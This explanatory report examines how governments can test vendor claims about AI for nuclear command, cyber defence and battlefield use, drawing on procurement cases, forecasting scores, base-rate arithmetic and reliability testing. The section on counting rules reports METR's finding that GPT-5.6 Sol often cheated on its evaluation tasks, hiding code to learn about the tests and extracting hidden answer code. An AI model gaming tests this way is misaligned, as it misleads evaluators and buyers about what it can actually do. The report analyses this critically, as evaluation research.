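# Testing vendor claims about AI for nuclear command and control, cyber defence and military systems

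## What is being sold, who buys it and how it is normally tested

Companies sell artificial intelligence to governments for three kinds of security work: warning of nuclear attack and commanding nuclear forces, defending computer networks, and fighting on the battlefield. A vendor claim is a seller's statement that its system performs one of these tasks to some standard, or improves on the way people do it now. Procurement due diligence means the checks a buyer makes on the product, its seller and the seller's evidence, before and after committing to buy. Armed forces have long run test ranges and test offices for this purpose, because makers of radars and tanks also tended to rate their own products highly. This arrangement is harder to apply to AI, partly because AI products behave differently from radars and partly because governments have begun to buy them through faster and looser contracts.

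### Nuclear command and its five functions

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, networks, procedures and people that a state uses to warn its leaders of attack and to direct and restrain its nuclear forces. The American system is among the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, and a Congressional Budget Office figure of $154 billion to sustain and modernise them from 2025 through 2034. Much of the equipment is old. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) dates the system's last significant upgrade to the 1980s and describes how it grew piecemeal over decades, with no overall design.

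The US government's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear weapons policy, lists five functions of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In plain terms, they are warning and attack characterisation, planning, conferencing, orders, and force management. The Atlantic Council's *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2024) quotes the list.

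Warning comes first and has to be quick because an intercontinental missile can reach the continental United States in under thirty minutes. Satellites pick up the heat of a launch within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track the missile in flight. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its official handbook, divides the work into four steps. In surveillance, sensors detect an event and report it. In correlation, staff combine that report with other sensor data and intelligence. In the step the handbook calls warning, operators check their automated displays by talking to the sensor sites. In assessment, the commander of North American Aerospace Defense Command judges the likelihood that an attack is in progress. The military looks for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as an infrared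 satellite and a radar, so that one fault cannot easily produce a convincing false alarm.

Planning has mostly happened by then. Staff prepare options for using nuclear weapons and revise them as circumstances change. Conferencing connects the president with senior advisers and commanders, who pass on the assessment and discuss a response. If the president decides to act, the forces must receive the decision in an authenticated emergency action message. John Harvey, a former Pentagon nuclear official, says this message must arrive even if some of the forces and communication links have not survived. Force management is the daily work of assigning, training, deploying and maintaining those forces so that they can carry out an order. Cortino and Murphy warn that in a real crisis the five functions would blur together as people worked under time pressure and tried to reconcile conflicting inputs.

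NC3 must always let the military carry out a launch that the president orders, whatever the conditions, and must never let a weapon launch or detonate by accident or without presidential authority. These requirements can conflict. An extra check before launch guards against accidents but also adds something that can fail when the order is real. A seller who promises faster warning or a quicker path from decision to order is making a claim about the "always" requirement, so a buyer has to ask separately how the same change affects the "never" requirement.

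### Classifiers, language models and agents

The word "AI" on a contract can refer to products that have little in common, and they fail in different ways.

A classifier labels data. Its maker trains it on many examples, some with the thing of interest and some without, until it can score new ones. The maker or the operator then chooses the score above which an alarm goes off. If someone later establishes the truth of each case, a tester can count the classifier's mistakes.

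A language model produces text in response to text. Its developer trains it on a very large amount of writing and then adjusts it to follow instructions. Militaries use it mostly to summarise, draft and advise. Its errors are hard to count, because two different summaries of the same reports can both be acceptable and a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one.

An agent is a product that takes actions, usually a language model that software has connected to tools. The model selects a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model marks the goal as met. An agent's mistake may already have changed something in the world by the time anybody notices it. The table gives an example of each product in each market. The nuclear column shows jobs that a seller might offer to do, whether or not any such product is in service.

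| | Nuclear command | Cyber defence | Battlefield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Flags an infrared signal as a possible missile launch | Flags a file or a login as hostile | Marks vehicles in drone video |
| Language model | Condenses incoming reports for officers preparing a conference | Explains a batch of alerts to an analyst | Drafts an intelligence summary for a commander |
| Agent | Re-points sensors for a second look at a suspicious event | Cuts an infected computer off from the network | Reroutes supply convoys as roads close |

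Products often combine several kinds of system. Allen Control Systems, a weapons maker, announced in July 2026 that the US Marine Corps had chosen its Bullfrog, an autonomous weapon for use against drones. Such a weapon needs something like a classifier to tell a drone from a bird, and machinery to act on the result. Other products are related to a market but not part of it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US warhead stockpile, worked with the AI company Anthropic from August 2025 on a tool to detect when people are misusing nuclear-weapons knowledge from an AI system (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). That tool is a classifier, but it has no part in commanding nuclear forces, so a good score for it would not be evidence about how well AI performs in missile warning.

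Policy already limits what a company can sell in the way of agents for nuclear command. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the commitment beyond the launch order to the warning and advice that come before it.

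### The market

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, four developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The government could spend up to $200 million on each award, or $800 million in total. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", meaning chains of work that AI agents carry out, across a variety of mission areas (CDAO, 2025). The awards left open which missions the money would serve, as Albon noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). OpenAI's award was a prototype agreement, a flexible kind of contract outside the ordinary purchasing rules, and DefenseScoop found no detail in the Pentagon's notice about what the company would build.

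In a larger round in May 2026, the Department of Defense, which has also called itself the War Department since September 2025, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Some of these companies develop models, while others are better known for chips or for renting out computing power. A source told the Los Angeles Times, in *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon*, that Nvidia's deal concerned its Nemotron models, which customers use to build agents. The department did not disclose what it was paying, and an official told the newspaper that some of the eight companies had active contracts while others had agreements but were still awaiting formal contracts. Permission to run software on a classified network does not establish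 how often the software is right.

Anthropic was not among the eight. It had insisted on terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply chain risk after talks broke down, as Vincent (2026) recounts in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. A federal court in California ruled for Anthropic in August 2026 under one statute, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the company's exclusion in September under a broader one, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case, and on November 18 the government urged the court to refuse, Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny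 Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

Military users often use these models through another company's product. The CDAO offers them through the Maven Smart System, a data and targeting platform built by Palantir, and through an Army workspace that runs on Ask Sage's software. Performance claims can therefore come from the model's developer, the firm that built the product around it, or the government office promoting the purchase. A product's components can also change while its name stays the same. Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael told reporters that by September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work off Anthropic's models, and that it had moved the Maven work months earlier. He said the department had been wrong to rely on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute.

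Officials also make performance claims. In its May announcement, the War Department reported that more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, its in-house AI platform, that they had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months, and that the platform was "cutting many tasks from months to days". Only the last claim is about performance rather than use, and the department named no task and published no measurement to support it. In September, Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok "way faster than both". He may be right, but he gave no numbers, and his department was in court against Anthropic at the time.

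The cyber market is different because most network-defence products are commercial, and banks and hospitals buy them as well as ministries. A government is one customer among thousands, with less power to dictate how the maker builds or tests the product. The customers are not only American. OpenAI lists cyber-defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

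### From requirement to fielding

The process for testing military equipment ordinarily begins before the equipment exists, with a written requirement that states what the force needs in terms a tester can measure. Even nuclear command follows this pattern. National policy requires NC3 to be "assured, reliable, and resilient", which is too general to test, so the Department of Defense has turned those words into specific criteria and checks parts of the system against them through exercises, tests and analysis.

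An invented example is a gun that finds and shoots down small drones by itself. The requirement might be that it hit nine out of ten drones that come within a kilometre, by day or night. In the developmental test that follows, engineers set the gun up on a range, fly drones at it along known paths and check whether it meets its technical specification. When it misses, they look for the fault, fix it and try again. These engineers often work for the maker, which is acceptable because the test is meant to find and fix faults.

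An operational test checks whether ordinary users can carry out the mission with the equipment under realistic conditions. Marines with ordinary training now operate the gun in poor weather, while somebody jams the radios and some of the drones overhead are friendly. US law bars major programmes from starting full-scale production until this stage is complete. The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees these tests and reports on them to Congress. The department cut that office's staff in 2025. In the textbook order, a senior official decides whether to field the equipment only after this testing and reporting.

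People often confuse testing, evaluation and the decision to buy. Testing produces data, for example that a gun hit 78 drones out of 100. Evaluation judges the data. An evaluator might find that 78 falls short of the requirement, but that marines hit only 40 with their current weapons, or that most of the misses came in fog. The official who decides whether to buy the gun also has to weigh cost, urgency and what the enemy is doing, and may reasonably buy one that failed its requirement or turn down one that met it. So when a seller reports that the Pentagon "tested" its product, or that a unit "selected" it, the buyer still has to find out what data exist and who judged them.

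Many AI purchases skip parts of this sequence. Experimental projects and research contracts may not require testing and evaluation or a risk assessment, according to the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the institute, argues that the Pentagon's projects with frontier AI companies need these checks anyway, because the Pentagon describes their purpose as addressing critical national security challenges. She adds that independent assessment of a company's claims has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. A fair objection is that prototypes exist to find out whether an idea works, and full operational testing of every prototype would leave little time to build any. This objection holds while people treat the tool as a prototype, but it is weaker once the tool has a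 million users.

### Why the buyer knows less than the seller

Developers of large models generally keep their training data secret, for commercial and legal reasons. A buyer therefore cannot rule out that the test questions were in the training data, in which case a high score shows memory more than skill. The buyer also cannot tell whether a classifier that works well over one country's terrain was trained on anything like another's. Nor can the buyer take a model apart to see how it was made, as it could with a truck, because doing so is still a research problem, even for the people who trained the model.

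Government secrecy makes testing harder still, because the seller usually cannot see the classified mission and has to draw its evidence from public tests and commercial customers. In 2026, hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified work, arguing in part that harmful use could happen without their knowledge, the Los Angeles Times reported. Claims of benefit are hard to check for the same reason. Classification limits how much the company can share with the military about the model, how much the military can share about the job, and whether outside researchers can check the result.

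Closing that gap takes people who understand both, and government has few of them. A programme office can have experts in radar or logistics but nobody who has trained a large model, and the companies compete hard to hire people who have. The office then tends to rely on the seller for advice on how to test the product.

Even an honest claim may not hold on the buyer's own systems. One US official told Vincent in September 2026 that the department should "not oversell where we are in the AI journey". At home, with a paid subscription to Anthropic's Claude, the official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official said this was because GenAI.mil had no programming interface, could not access the user's inbox and gave the official no way to build agents. That last complaint is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of thousands of agents the department had counted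 in May, unless access varies between users or the department counts as an "agent" something much simpler than the official had in mind.

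## What a performance claim must state before it can be tested

A buyer can test a performance claim only if some possible result would show it to be wrong. Much sales language fails this requirement. SoftwareOne, an online software marketplace, lists a product called Guardian, which it says helps governments and militaries respond to crises "with greater speed and accuracy". Nobody can check that without knowing what the speed and accuracy are greater than. Guardian's maker, the Silicon Valley company Rhombus Power, sponsored a technology expo held by SCSP, an American think tank. In an announcement by SCSP (2025), Rhombus Power's chief executive, Anshu Roy, said that those who combine data, AI and expert judgment into one system "will operate at the critical speed of relevance", a claim that no measurement of speed could confirm or refute.

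### Rewriting "improves decision speed"

Suppose a company offers a language model that "improves decision speed" to an air-defence headquarters, where duty officers watch for unidentified aircraft and recommend how to respond. To make this claim testable, the company and the headquarters have to specify its eight parts. The right-hand column of the table gives an invented example.

| Part | What it settles | The claim, rewritten |
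|---|---|---|
| Task | Where the job starts and ends | From the first radar report of an unidentified aircraft to the duty officer's written recommendation |
| Configuration | The exact model version, instructions, tools, data connections and settings | Version 4.2 with the company's standard instructions, connected to the radar log and flight plans, with no internet access |
| Data | The cases in the test and where they come from | 60 scenarios that the headquarters wrote from its own records and the company has not seen |
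| Conditions | Who uses the product, and in what circumstances | Ordinary duty officers with two days' training, on night shifts, with one data feed down in a third of the scenarios |
| Comparator | What the product has to beat | Equally experienced officers using the present software on the same scenarios |
| Metric | The quantity that testers measure | Median time per scenario, which falls by at least three minutes |
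| Rule for counting success | Which results count, and as what | Senior officers who do not know which group wrote a recommendation judge it; an unacceptable one counts as taking the full 30 minutes allowed |
| Uncertainty | How far chance could have moved the result | The 95 per cent confidence interval for the saving lies wholly above three minutes |

A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range that testers calculate from their data by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated tests. If the interval for the time saved runs from one minute to two, the product helps but the company's claim is wrong. If it runs from one minute to six, the test was too small to decide, and the headquarters needs to test with more officers or scenarios.

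Configuration is easy to overlook. A company could truthfully report that a job takes 20 minutes, as it did for Vincent's official at home, even though the same job would take four hours on the government's more restricted system.

The rule for counting success keeps a fast but careless tool from scoring well. An officer who pastes in the model's first answer without reading it will usually finish before a colleague who checks. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, warns that speed and quality often compete, and that speed is easier to measure. Counting each bad recommendation as the full 30 minutes is crude, but it penalises careless speed. If bad recommendations were left out instead, the average would include the tool's quick successes but not its failures.

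A company with hundreds of customers does not have to write a separate claim for every headquarters, because each buyer can supply part of it. The company can state its system's configuration, what it measured and how. The buyer can add the task, the conditions and how the work is done now. The finished claim will be narrow, and a good result in one air-defence headquarters will be weak evidence of how the system would perform in a supply depot.

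### Rhombus Power's 25,000 accurate predictions

A claim can contain precise numbers and still lack most of these parts. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that Ambient, another Rhombus product, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 per cent) were accurate. The magazine takes these figures from a report it published the year before the article, and comments that this accuracy might not be high enough for starting a nuclear conflict.

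The remark depends on the score being evidence about nuclear conflict, which nobody can check without the list of predictions. Thirty-two thousand predictions a year is about 88 a day, so presumably most concerned small events, such as whether a certain airfield would be busier than usual the following week. Many could also be near copies of one another. A system that predicts every morning that one country will not invade its neighbour that day gets 365 correct predictions a year from a single judgment.

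The difficulty of the questions matters as much as their subject. Conflict Forecast, an academic project that predicts outbreaks of violence from news articles, finds that about 90 per cent of conflicts begin within two years of an earlier one ending in the same country, according to The National's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion* (2023). A forecaster can therefore do quite well by naming countries that have recently been at war. Governments most need warning of wars in countries that have long been peaceful, but these are rare and much harder to foresee. Even when researchers can predict where a conflict will start, they still struggle to predict when.

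A buyer would also want to know how a forecaster who always said "nothing will change" would have scored on the same 32,000 questions. If something changed in one case out of ten, that forecaster would have been right 90 per cent of the time and would have beaten Ambient without any data at all. If something changed in half the cases, the same forecaster would have scored 50 per cent, and Ambient's 78 would be impressive. The published totals fit either story. (Rare events distort accuracy figures in other ways too, which the next section works through.)

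Rhombus also needs to state when it recorded each prediction, and in what words. These details matter for its best-known forecast, that Russia would launch a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Bajak (2024) reports in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* that Rhombus predicted the invasion "with 80% certainty" four months ahead for a US government client, but he cites no record of the forecast. Roy told The National that in late 2021 Guardian detected unusual activity at certain strategic locations, and by examining purchases and other patterns around them found people behaving as though they were preparing "for the long haul". According to The New Republic, Stanley McChrystal, a retired general who advises the company, has written that it predicted the invasion better than the US national security apparatus did.

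All of this may be true. To check it, a buyer would need a dated copy of the forecast, including its deadline for the invasion. Checking McChrystal's comparison would also require the probability that US agencies gave on the same day. The buyer would also want to see every other invasion to which Rhombus gave an 80 per cent probability that year, because a company that issues enough warnings will be right about some of them. The client may well hold these records, and another government could ask for them in confidence.

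Rhombus officials also told Politico, in remarks quoted by The New Republic, that the company helped calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that could have looked like nuclear escalation but was not. Preventing such a false alarm would be very valuable, but the claim is very hard to verify because someone would have to establish what Indian or American officials would have concluded without the product.

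These stories have affected the market whether or not they are accurate. SCSP's *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025) attributes growing interest in using AI for early warning partly to reports that commercial AI systems predicted events leading up to the invasion.

### Scoring a forecast that comes with a probability

"We are 80 per cent certain that Russia will invade" is a more useful forecast than "Russia will invade", because the client learns how much doubt remains. But it is harder to score, because the forecaster has not been proved wrong if Russia does not invade.

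The usual solution is the Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)² over all the questions, where p is the forecast probability, between 0 and 1, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. If a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance of an invasion, the forecast scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the invasion happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who says 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

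This invented example shows what the score measures that a count of correct answers misses. Each week for ten weeks, three forecasters estimate how likely a country is to test a missile that week. The country does so in two of the ten weeks.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Correct, counting anything above 50% as "yes" | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says no | 0% every week | 8 of 10 | 0.20 |
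| Knows only the average | 20% every week | 8 of 10 | 0.16 |
| AI product | 70% in both test weeks, 60% in two quiet weeks, 10% in the other six | 8 of 10 | 0.096 |

All three are 80 per cent accurate. The AI product has by far the best Brier score because it gave high probabilities in the weeks when a test happened and low ones in most of the others. It also made its two mistakes with low confidence, and the Brier score penalises these less than confident mistakes.

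The Brier score also removes any reason to exaggerate. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but announces p, its expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is smallest when p equals q. So a company that expects a buyer to use the score does best by stating what it believes.

A low Brier score can come from easy questions, so the comparison with "always says no" or with the average has to use the same list of questions. The score also treats every question as equally important, so missing a missile test counts the same as missing a truck convoy. The 0.04 for Ukraine is a good score, but one forecast proves very little, because a guesser who said 80 per cent would have received the same score.

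### How the counting rule can change a result

A performance claim must state the rule for counting success, because that rule can change the result. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that measures what AI systems can do, found this in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks and reports a "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, measured by the time a person would take, that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run.

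GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often in METR's evaluation, and METR detected more cheating by it than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

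METR's standard rule counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted the attempts as successes, the estimate passed 270 hours, far beyond the range in which it considers its tasks reliable. When it excluded the attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, but this left several of the longest tasks with no data, and the interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

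A seller could quote any of these figures and point to an evaluation by an outside group. Which figure a buyer should use depends on what the buyer wants to know. An agency that wants software written should count cheating as failure, because code that passes a test only by cheating is useless to it. An agency worried about what the model could do for an attacker has some reason to look at the cheating, since finding hidden files is a skill attackers use. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats, so two testers who count cheating the same way could still get different results.

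The same problem could easily arise in a military test. An agent told to find intruders in an exercise network might find them by reading the organisers' script. If the testers have not decided beforehand how to score that, they will have to decide after seeing whether the product passed.

### What vendors write when governments ask

Sellers often leave out these details even when a customer asks for them. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, has a form called the AI FactSheet, with 23 open questions about a product's purpose, data, performance and oversight. In *Disclosure or Marketing*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from government.

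Reviewers of 39 vendor FactSheets asked for less than the eight parts above. They reasoned that a reader needs at least the dataset and the metric to interpret a performance result. Twenty-one of the FactSheets reported no performance results, though 18 of those named a metric. Some vendors gave scores, but with descriptions such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so no outsider could repeat one or compare two products on the same cases. Vendors were much better at stating what their tools were for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got full marks for this.

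Some of the numbers vendors did provide measured something other than correctness. One vendor reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which has the same weakness as "improves decision speed" because it leaves out whether the reports were any good.

Vendors held back partly because they worried about legal risk and about competitors, who can use public records laws to obtain what a company writes to a government. "Everything's FOIAed," said one, referring to the Freedom of Information Act. Another did not want to describe the company's methods because "that's our edge". Many vendors had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data it was trained on. These are good reasons not to publish methods or training data, but weaker reasons to leave out test results, because a company can report an error rate and describe the test without revealing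 how it built the product. Legal risk is perhaps the exception, because a claim of "high accuracy" commits a company to very little, while a customer can hold it to a specific number and it can face legal penalties if that number is false.

These vendors were selling local governments tools for jobs like reviewing building permits and spotting urban blight, and the forms were voluntary. The share that left out results, 21 in 39, can't be assumed to hold for defence vendors. A defence ministry can sign a confidentiality agreement, which deals with much of the worry about competitors, and its contracts are large enough that vendors will tolerate awkward questions. But a vendor that has never seen the classified mission may have no relevant results to report. Kuehnert and colleagues advise governments to treat a FactSheet as the start of a conversation and to rely on independent audits, pilots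 and testing for technical judgment.

### False, untested, or about a different task

A claim should be called false when a fair test contradicts it, not when it merely lacks evidence. Suppose the maker of the drone gun in the previous section says that it hits nine drones out of ten, and on the range it hits 78 out of 100. The 95 per cent interval for its true hit rate is then about 69 to 85 per cent, so the claim is false, at least in those conditions. Eight hits out of ten would not have contradicted the claim, because the interval would have been about 49 to 94 per cent, which includes the claimed 90 per cent.

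Military leaders credit Project Maven, the programme that produced the Maven Smart System, with greatly cutting the time it takes to find and strike targets. Toh and Ayoub (2026) mention this among the promises about military AI in *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, but object that many claims of effectiveness "remain untested". They also question whether the Pentagon can get the data it would need to check these claims, since many of the systems are proprietary. Maven may still be as fast as military leaders say. Until a claim has been tested, the sensible response is to pay for a test or pay less for the product.

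When a claim is true but concerns a different task, the problem is harder to notice because the evidence can be excellent. In 2019 Rhombus worked with US intelligence agencies on Sable Spear, an operation to find Chinese companies trafficking fentanyl. Bajak reports that it found twice as many companies and 400 per cent more people in illegal or suspicious trade than human analysts had found alone. If every lead was sound, the result is good evidence that the company's software can find leads in public data when investigators have time to check them. Officers deciding whether a missile is in the air have only minutes, and a wrong lead could do far more harm than wasting an investigator's time. Critics also apply a result to the wrong task when they read Ambient's 78 per cent as its chance of being right about a nuclear attack.

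A government may need more from a forecast of war than accuracy. Linda Weissgold, a former deputy director of the CIA for analysis, told Bajak that she doubted any president would accept "the black box just told me so". United Nations University has similarly argued that accuracy is not enough when a system produces probabilities without explaining them. If a president needs reasons, giving them is part of the task, and the claim has to include it. A tester could plant wrong forecasts among the right ones and see whether analysts who read the product's explanations catch the wrong ones more often than analysts who see only the probabilities.

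## Rare events and the limits of accuracy figures

Ambient's 78 per cent figure was hard to interpret because nobody outside the company could see the questions. But an accuracy figure can mislead even a buyer who has seen every question if the product looks for something very rare, such as a nuclear attack or an intrusion among the millions of records a computer network produces.

### Bayes' rule

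A test of an alarm usually produces two rates. The detection rate is the share of real threats that set it off, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. An officer who hears the alarm wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that this alarm is real. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives the answer, but it needs a third number, the base rate, which is how often real threats occur among all the cases examined. In words, the chance that an alarm is real is the number of real alarms to expect divided by the number of all alarms to expect. As a formula, where the upright bar means "given":

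P(threat | alarm) = P(threat) × P(alarm | threat) ÷ [P(threat) × P(alarm | threat) + P(no threat) × P(alarm | no threat)]

Stefan Axelsson's 2000 computer-security paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* explains the rule with a medical test. The test is right for 99 per cent of people who have a disease and 99 per cent of people who don't, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 100 have the disease and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people. A person who tests positive therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of being ill. Most people guess much higher because they forget how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

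### A missile-warning product

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A government runs a vendor's classifier for ten years to assess 1,000 events a day, such as flashes of heat that a satellite detects. The classifier raises a false alarm on one harmless event in a million and detects 99.9 per cent of attacks. The chance of one real attack during the decade is 1 per cent.

Over ten years the classifier assesses 3.65 million events, so the government should expect about 3.65 false alarms and 0.01 real ones (a 1 per cent chance of an attack times a 99.9 per cent chance of detecting it). When an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is 0.01 divided by 3.66, or about 0.3 per cent. The chance of an attack is the least certain input, so the table varies only that.

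| Assumed chance of one attack in the decade | Expected real alarms | Expected false alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 3.7 | 0.03% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 3.7 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 3.7 | 2.7% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 3.7 | 12% |

Nobody knows which row is right, but most alarms are false in every row. The company could still truthfully advertise an accuracy of 99.9999 per cent, though a system that never raised an alarm would probably score higher.

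Better detection would hardly help, since the last column would look the same even if the classifier caught every attack instead of 99.9 per cent of them. Fewer false alarms would help a lot, but at a 1 per cent chance of attack, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 365 million before an alarm was as likely to be real as false.

The alarm is still useful. Before it sounded, the chance that any particular event was an attack was about one in 365 million. Afterwards it is about one in 370, which is high enough to justify checking a second source. The base rate also changes with circumstances. Suppose that in a severe crisis the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 per cent. The classifier has only a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm that day, so an alarm would be about 91 per cent likely to be real. But this result depends on the estimated chance of an attack, which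 frightened officials may set too high, leading them to trust the alarm too much. Unusual military activity in a crisis could also raise the false alarm rate.

### Axelsson's small computer network

Axelsson wrote about intrusion detection systems, which watch a computer network for signs of an attack. He imagined a site with a few dozen computers, a couple of dozen users and one security officer who has other duties. The computers produce a million log records a day. He treated every ten records as one event, giving 100,000 events a day. He assumed that two of these events were attempted intrusions.

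Suppose a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on 1 harmless event in 100,000. In a day it will raise two real alarms and about one false one, so about two in three alarms are real. If the detector catches only 70 per cent of intrusions, that share falls to 58 per cent. If instead the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the share falls to about 2 per cent, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits these systems much more than their ability to recognise an attack does.

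The officer would have time to investigate one false alarm a day. Axelsson's concern was that people stop believing an alarm that is often wrong. He found no experiments on security staff, but research on operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most would have lost all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

Axelsson then compared this standard with published tests of detectors from the late 1990s. Several had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. A few came close to the standard, including the best performer in an evaluation for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. But the detectors in that evaluation were much worse at catching attacks that were new to them. He also suspected that the organisers had not varied the harmless traffic between training and testing, which would have made the false alarm rates look too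 low. These results are too old for judging today's products, but the arithmetic still applies.

Axelsson assumed the base rate himself and called it subjective. An intruder who used a stolen password for weeks would leave traces in many more than ten records and would be easier to find. A buyer should therefore repeat the calculation with figures from its own network. Axelsson also wrote that it would take as much work to prove that detectors could never meet his standard as to prove that they could.

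A defender can also judge alarms together instead of one at a time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. With 70 per cent detection and a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, one alarm on Axelsson's network has about a 1.4 per cent chance of being real. If a second alarm follows about the same activity, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the chance rises to about 91 per cent. Network defenders can often wait for that second alarm, but missile-warning officers have only minutes to make a decision.

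### How many clean trials a claim needs

The false alarm rate used so far is an assumption. To verify it, a buyer has to run the product on many harmless events, and a simple rule gives the number needed.

If the product raises a false alarm on each event with probability p, the chance that it raises none in n events is (1 − p)ⁿ. The buyer wants enough events that a product with a false-alarm rate of p or higher would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, so (1 − p)ⁿ has to be 0.05 or less. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 100, a tester needs about 300 trials without a failure.

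For the missile-warning product, the rule requires three million events without a false alarm, which would take a little over eight years at 1,000 events a day. One false alarm would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million events. Good products would also often fail the test. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of one in two million, half what the company claims, would pass only 22 per cent of the time. To have a 74 per cent chance of passing, it would need a rate of about one in ten million.

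The claim of 99.9 per cent detection needs a separate test, with about 3,000 attacks and no misses. There are no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack, so the testers would have to stage or simulate all 3,000.

The rule also assumes that the trials are representative of the events the product will meet in use, and independent, so that a failure on one says nothing about the next. Failures often come in clusters instead. Sunlight on a bank of cloud might confuse a classifier for an hour and then not again for years. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, deal with this by adding a second number, λ, the chance that one failure is followed directly by another. The chance of passing n trials then becomes:

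(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p ÷ (1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹

If trials are independent, a product with a false alarm rate of one in a million has a 5 per cent chance of passing the three-million-event test. That chance rises to 74 per cent if λ is 0.9 and to 97 per cent if λ is 0.99. The product still raises just as many false alarms in the long run, but they come in a few bursts that the test will probably miss.

### Two papers from 1993

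Engineers faced this problem when they began using software to control aircraft and nuclear reactors. Two papers published in 1993 argued that testing alone could not show that such software was as reliable as its users needed.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, it would run for ten billion hours between failures. A tester would expect to wait more than a million years for one copy to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies.

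They also examined whether testers could fix bugs as they found them and extrapolate the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure on each input had fallen from 98 per cent after the first fix to under 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target. At ten inputs a second, testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of those bugs.

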